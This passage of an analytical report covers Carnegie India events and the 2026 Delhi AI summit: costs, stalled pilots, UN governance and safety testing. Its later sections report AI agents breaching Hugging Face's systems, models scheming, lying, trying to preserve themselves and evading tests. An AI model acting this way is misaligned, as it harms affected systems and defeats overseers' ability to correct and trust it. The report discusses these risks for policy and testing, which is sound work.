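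Farmers are unlikely to pay for AI services themselves. Participants at a closed workshop on farm technology in April said that AI must not add to farmers' production costs, and those at a similar session in December wanted private companies that profit from the service to pay. A ministry or company therefore has to fund the service every year, and a small difference in the cost of each answer can decide whether the service continues after its first grant ends.

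Cutting costs can also reduce accuracy, because small models are cheaper to run but generally make more mistakes. In this example, an error rate of 1 percent would mean more than 8 million wrong answers a year. The public panel on compute in December suggested that developers could ease this trade-off by storing answers to common questions, compressing their models or running them on the user's own device. The panel also said that not every task needs the most accurate model.

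### Why pilots stall

Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India argued for deployment again in December. He said that discussions in the United States and China are often about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while India focuses on what AI can do now for farmers, patients and students. According to an ANI report in Lokmat Times, he cited a service that uses AI to advise 16 million Indian farmers on crop decisions in 19 or 20 languages. He did not think the government wanted to regulate AI while it was still developing, though he expected some regulation eventually.

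The contrast between research and deployment is a little overstated. Research on more powerful systems also produces cheaper and better models that Indian services can adopt, as Nilekani's remark about replacing old models implies. But Chaudhuri was right that better models don't reach farmers on their own.

The public session on the coming summit's results discussed why India had chosen "impact" as the theme. The panel thought that developing countries would gain more from scalable solutions that fit local conditions than from frontier research. Saurabh Garg's working group was planning a platform for finding and obtaining compute, datasets in many languages, and specialised models that run on small devices. Debjani Ghosh's group, which the Netherlands and Indonesia co-chaired with India, wanted more promising tools to get beyond a trial, a problem that IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth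 & Social Good Working Group* calls the "pilot-to-scale" gap.

The four practitioners on the next panel had experienced this gap first-hand, having built their tools because public services were falling short. They said pilots usually stalled because the government was not ready for the tool, and seldom mainly because of the model's performance. Procurement rules did not suit the tool, the state owned the data, frontline staff had little time or training, and nobody could change established routines. Free cloud credits covered early experiments, but someone then had to pay the recurring costs. In health and education, users also wanted a person to oversee the AI's decisions.

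Other participants blamed how sponsors design pilots. A typical trial tests whether a model works, but not whether an office can afford it or run it every day with its existing staff. Donors often pay for a health tool that the government has not promised to adopt, so the tool may succeed in its trial and still have no budget afterwards.

Sunil Wadhwani said that the technical model is only 30 percent of a solution and that the other 70 percent is getting it to people and into their daily work. This split is a rule of thumb, but it fits what the practitioners described. He wanted tools that work with poor internet connections, use local languages and are simple enough for a primary school teacher. He was more optimistic about tools connected to a national health database, which he thought could reach hundreds of millions of people instantly. That is hard to reconcile with his 70 percent figure,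 because connecting a tool to the database could make it available in every clinic without getting nurses to use it.

Carnegie India's accounts of the two events give no measured results for any of these AI tools. Chaudhuri's figure of 16 million is the number of farmers reached, and it does not show whether they followed the advice or earned more because of it. Wadhwani said his institute's work on children's reading in their mother tongue helps reduce drop-out rates, but the published summary gives no before-and-after rates. Krishnan cited Krishi AI, in agriculture, as an early success but gave no figure. The clearest count of people who benefited was Morocco's figure for free medical coverage, which came from a digital identity system, not AI.

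Evaluators could test whether farm advice works by comparing the yields or incomes of farmers who receive it with those of similar farmers who do not. They would need several seasons of data, because one good monsoon can make even bad advice seem to work. Participants in the December session on agriculture also wanted checks over multiple crop cycles, partly because farmers have good reason to distrust a system with no track record.

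A fair assessment would also count the harm. Wadhwani warned that AI is automating entry-level work in law, accounting and coding faster than new jobs appear, and that people who recommend retraining don't know what the new jobs will be. India's IT industry, which Krishnan expected to benefit from AI, employs many entry-level coders.

### What the February 2026 summit adopted

The declaration of the India AI Impact Summit includes many of the same priorities. The Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published it with a list of 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund, IFAD. The table compares the declaration with five priorities from "India's AI Summit: From Action to Impact", a closed session held on 10 April 2025. Participants also wanted a role for small businesses and smaller cities.

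| Priority in April 2025 | Related content of the February 2026 declaration |
|---|---|
| AI that directly benefits agriculture, education and health | Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary initiative to help countries copy and expand successful uses |
| Ways to finance AI projects that last | No funding commitment |
| Fair access to technology under export controls | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for access to basic AI resources; no mention of export controls |
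| Governance based on dignity, development and practical results | A preamble about welfare for all; voluntary principles for retraining workers |
| Continuity with commitments from earlier summits | A general reference to existing initiatives, without naming the earlier summits |

This overlap does not show that the conference shaped the declaration. Krishnan's ministry was already preparing the summit when he spoke in April. By December, Ghosh and Garg were discussing early versions of the Commons and the charter, which came out of the official working groups. The same officials spoke at both events, so similar ideas would have appeared at both even if Carnegie India had influenced nobody.

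The declaration also requires very little of its endorsers. They "take note of" the charter and the Commons, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without committing anyone to it. The weak wording probably made it easier to bring in both China and the United States, which had not joined the Paris statement a year earlier. But the December panel had wanted measures of impact that mean the same thing in every country, and the declaration has no common measure, target or deadline.

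Singh (2026), an associate fellow at Carnegie India, argues that the summit established the spread of AI to ordinary users as a legitimate basis for international cooperation, rather than something to address only after safety. The declaration's list of endorsers supports her point about diplomacy. But getting useful services to more people will depend on national budgets and procurement offices, which the declaration does not cover.

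The Commons could help those offices if it includes failed pilots as well as successful ones. NeGD (2026) describes it as a repository of AI uses and "success stories" from around the world, but a ministry planning a farm service would also need to know which pilots ended when their cloud credits ran out, and how much they had spent per answer.

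## The case for common rules and safeguards

A ministry can test a farm-advice service before buying it, but it has little say over how a foreign company trained the underlying model. Rules shared by several countries might give it more. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, argued more broadly for such rules in a video message to the April summit. By Carnegie India's account, he warned that national AI strategies were fragmenting and that governments acting separately could leave the Global South behind. He wanted a common framework that still respects national sovereignty.

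Gill offered five principles for AI governance: it should include everyone, serve the public interest, handle data responsibly, involve companies and civil society as well as governments, and follow the UN Charter, human rights law and the UN's development goals. He was mainly concerned with who makes the rules and who benefits, and none of his principles covers testing models or limiting what they can do. Other speakers raised different dangers, such as biased systems, hackers and wrong answers. A rule that addresses one of these may do nothing about the others.

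### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Gill welcomed two new UN projects, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly did not formally create until August 2025. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Just over a week later, the United States endorsed the Delhi summit's much less demanding declaration.

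The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Gill coordinates the panel's secretariat, but the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not approve the findings.

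The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement: AI holds promise if countries weigh the risks and build their own capacity; deep divides in computing power and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone. These points do not settle who should do what.

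The division was sharper in the consultations before the meeting. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* reported that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including civil society, academia and the private sector, put safety first. Indian officials therefore had much the same priorities as other governments when they made access and deployment the main themes in Delhi.

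The second dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance before a UN review that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Meanwhile, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions. Gill had worried about too many national strategies, and there may soon be too many international forums as well.

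### Harmonised rules, but which ones?

The April panel "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence" called for regulations that match across borders. Most of its speakers worked for technology companies, which have an interest in matching rules because a firm that sells in 50 countries would rather comply with one set than 50. Small developers may need common rules even more because they cannot afford a legal team for each market.

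The panel cited the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct as examples. The Act is a binding law that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI and penalises companies that break it. The Hiroshima code, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI, is voluntary. Countries could harmonise their rules around either one. Carnegie India's summary does not record which the panelists preferred, and a German official and an American software company might well have disagreed.

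On fairness, the panel recommended wider access to AI and to safety tools that help developers find and remove bias. A start-up could then check, for instance, whether its loan model rejects more women than men with similar incomes. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Participants in a closed session in December were less hopeful about removing bias, saying that biases of gender, caste, religion, race and region change over time and are hard to eliminate, so someone has to make explicit trade-offs.

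The panelists also expected AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to displace workers. The summary mentions data predicting "significant job losses by 2030" but gives no figure or source. The panelists proposed retraining people in skills that AI can enhance. Sunil Wadhwani's objection in December, that nobody knows what the new jobs will be, applies to this proposal too.

### Rules for attackers or rules for AI

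The April panelists on AI and cybersecurity said AI detects threats faster and more accurately. But it also helps attackers make deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), send more phishing messages and use malware that acts on its own, and it lowers the skill needed for cyberterrorism.

The panel recommended norms about behaviour over norms about AI. A norm against cyberattacks on hospitals, for example, applies whether or not the attacker uses AI, and diplomats don't have to renegotiate it whenever the technology changes. The panel accepted that voluntary norms may work less well than binding rules, but thought they could still set standards for states. It also wanted governments to plan for quick recovery from attacks instead of relying on prevention alone.

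One recommendation from the April summit, for technical standards for marking AI-generated content (for example with watermarks), fits badly with a technology-neutral approach. Ordinary fraud law covers a deepfake scam, but a watermarking standard has to specify what AI companies must build into their products. So even people who prefer technology-neutral norms seem to want some rules specific to AI.

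The case for such rules grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributed the breach to a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Rules on how developers test and contain their agents might have helped, but a norm on state behaviour would not have helped much, because no state ordered the attack.

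The cybersecurity panel cited the UN's 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as evidence that countries can still cooperate. Carnegie India writes that 120 countries adopted it, but this is roughly the number of co-sponsors. The United States sponsored the resolution, 123 countries co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus with the support of all 193 members, according to AP's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (2024). Support from all members is stronger evidence of cooperation in 2024 than support from 120 would be. But in less than two years, the United States went from leading that resolution to voting against the scientific panel.

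### Safety as everyday reliability

The fullest discussion of safety took place on 11 December 2025, in a closed session called "Safe AI Use Cases at Scale". According to Carnegie India, participants wanted to move from abstract debates about risk to what goes wrong when millions of people use a system for farming, health, education or public services.

They called safety a "socio-technical" problem, meaning that it depends on laws, institutions and habits as well as on the model. They drew a comparison with UPI, India's payment system, which people came to trust by using it and because they accept the institutions behind it. The comparison is limited because a customer can see when a payment fails, while a patient who gets bad advice may never find out. People can come to trust an unsafe service if its mistakes are hard to see.

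Participants also rejected a single safety standard for every sector. Some principles, such as reliability, transparency and human accountability, apply everywhere, but a service for farmers who cannot read needs different protections from one for doctors. In the separate session on education, participants worried about false answers, loss of privacy and pupils who stop thinking for themselves, which could happen even if a tutor gave only correct answers.

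They identified accountability as one of the main weaknesses. If an AI service tells a farmer to use the wrong pesticide, the company that trained the model can blame the start-up that adapted it, the start-up can blame the ministry's crop data, and the ministry can say the farmer was free to ignore the advice. As a partial remedy, participants in the healthcare session suggested that buyers stop treating AI as a software licence and assess liability, fit with existing work and continued monitoring before they sign a contract. A contract that settles who is liable for mistakes would give at least one party a reason to look for them.

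Another session that week proposed that governments publish test results showing how well domestic and foreign models perform in local languages and in fields such as agriculture and law. Companies have little commercial reason to improve their models in a language with few paying users, but they may not want to come last in a public ranking. Publishing the results would be a modest form of regulation, and India could start without waiting for an international agreement.

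### Why one good answer is not enough

Participants in the safety session said developers should test whole conversations, because failures often appear only after several exchanges. A conversation can drift from its original subject, the model can misread something the user said earlier, or a tool built for one field can start giving advice in another. The participants drew on experience with real services, including large ones for farmers.

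If each reply has a 1 percent chance of containing a harmful error, and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-reply conversation contains none is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. A developer who tested only single replies would report that the system is 99 percent safe and miss the higher risk in long conversations.

In practice, one error makes later errors more likely, because the model bases each reply on the earlier conversation. If it mistakes wheat rust for a lack of nitrogen in its second answer, it may recommend fertiliser in the third and a dose in the fourth. Suppose the chance of an error starts at 1 percent and rises by half a percentage point with every reply. The chance of at least one error in 20 replies is then about 70 percent.

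Errors can also cluster among certain users, such as speakers of a dialect that the model handles badly. If one user in ten faces a 10 percent chance of error in each reply and everyone else faces none, the average error rate is still 1 percent. Only about 9 percent of 20-reply conversations would then contain an error, half as many as in the independent case. But nearly nine in ten conversations with the affected group would contain one, and the overall average would not show this.

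Participants in the session recommended testing the user's whole journey, first in controlled environments and then with real users from the earliest stages. They wanted both field-specific checks, such as for safe pesticide doses, and general checks for every service. They valued benchmarks but did not think these could capture everything that happens in a village or clinic.

### Models that escape control

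The published summaries of the two events do not discuss AI models that deceive their overseers or escape human control. The April summary mentions worries about "sovereign control" of advanced AI, but that is about which governments control the technology. Each summary reduces a long discussion to a few paragraphs, so a speaker may still have raised deception or loss of human control.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the subject out. Indians already use AI for advice on crops and health, and the people with the least money and schooling are the least able to recover from bad advice. The most advanced models come from American and Chinese companies, and India has little influence over them. Indian researchers can probably do more good by testing how a model answers in Marathi than by studying whether a future model might resist shutdown.

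Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar later warned about the second kind of risk on Carnegie India's podcast, in the 16 April episode *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026). He headed the Carnegie Endowment at the time and had moved to Anthropic by December. When the host, Nidhi Singh, asked which AI risk people still do not take seriously enough, he chose loss of control. He said there was already "pretty clear evidence of scheming, of lying, of misrepresenting" by models, and that some had tried to preserve themselves in controlled experiments.

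Cuéllar compared the problem to controlling corporations, which people created and which bring great economic benefits but can also cause environmental disasters that no single person chose. The comparison makes the idea more familiar, although a government can fine a company or jail its directors and has no obvious equivalent penalty for an AI model. He did not want to slow AI development.

Some of the evidence he cited came from experiments. After the Hugging Face breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in September that the conditions for losing control had come together in a real system. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said misaligned goals had been observed in other cases too. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety either. It warned that current training can lead agents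 to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

This weakens the argument that India can leave the subject to others. Hugging Face was not the company testing the agents, and the panel warned that a local failure could spread across borders. According to Carnegie India, S. Krishnan also told the April summit that India would build AI, including agents, into its digital public infrastructure. Unlike a chatbot that gives bad advice, an agent connected to payments or welfare records could act on its mistake before anyone notices.

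The tests recommended at the December session would catch some of these problems, since longer trials give an agent more chances to misbehave. But they depend on a system behaving the same way in trials as in service, and an agent that recognises a test could pass it and act differently later. Village pilots are a poor way to detect this. Governments would need specialists who can examine models closely, and the cooperation of the companies that make them.

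### India's AI Safety Institute

This kind of testing is the usual job of an AI safety institute, a public body that studies models for dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour. The recommendations from the April summit include "setting up an AI Safety Institute rooted in democratic values". Electronics minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had already announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It was designed as a hub that works with universities and other research bodies, rather than as a single large laboratory.

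This design suits research on bias and Indian languages, where knowledge is spread across many universities. It is less suited to studying the most advanced models, which takes a concentrated team and access to models before companies release them. In the April 2026 podcast, Cuéllar called Britain's institute "very first-rate" and spoke of "some early efforts in countries like India". He added that the American institute had survived the change of government under a new name, with more emphasis on innovation and security.

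India may be able to get some of the expertise it lacks through cooperation between safety institutes, which was on the agenda of the closed session on US–India ties in December. But even strong institutes may not be enough. Brookings reported that participants at the AI meetings of summer 2026 generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluators outside the institutes.

### What the Delhi summit agreed on safety

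The February 2026 summit produced a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices for secure and reliable AI. A small country could use it to test a model without designing every test itself. According to The Asia Group, fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to study safety and train researchers.

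Eleven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and India's Sarvam AI, voluntarily pledged to publish, by the next summit, anonymised data on how people use AI, and to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. The second pledge addresses a safety concern, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hindi. But neither pledge covers dangerous abilities or loss of control, even though the companies called them "frontier" commitments. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to set risk thresholds and test models before release.

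On the podcast, Singh asked Cuéllar about critics' claims that nobody enforces summit declarations, that companies can walk away from their pledges and that the events are photo opportunities. She also asked whether the shift from existential risk to crop yields meant that the summits had matured or lost their focus.

Cuéllar took a position in between, arguing that people need to see what they could gain from AI before they will join a global conversation about its risks. This is probably the best defence of the Delhi agenda, since a government that expects no benefit from AI has little reason to spend time on rules for it. He also said eradicating smallpox, cutting nuclear weapons and protecting the ozone layer all took many meetings that seemed to achieve little.

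The ozone example also supports the critics. The Montreal Protocol worked because it bound governments to phase out particular chemicals by particular dates, and the Delhi summit produced no comparable agreement. Even Cuéllar, who was defending a process he had taken part in since Bletchley Park, found the earlier company pledges too vague. "We will do testing. What testing?" he asked. He also wanted to know how far outsiders would be involved and what companies would disclose. He acknowledged that there was still no assurance that developers do pre-release testing on every model that could help people build weapons.

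Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Cuéllar hoped countries would use it to share better methods of testing for scheming and loss of control, and to study how AI is changing families and workplaces.
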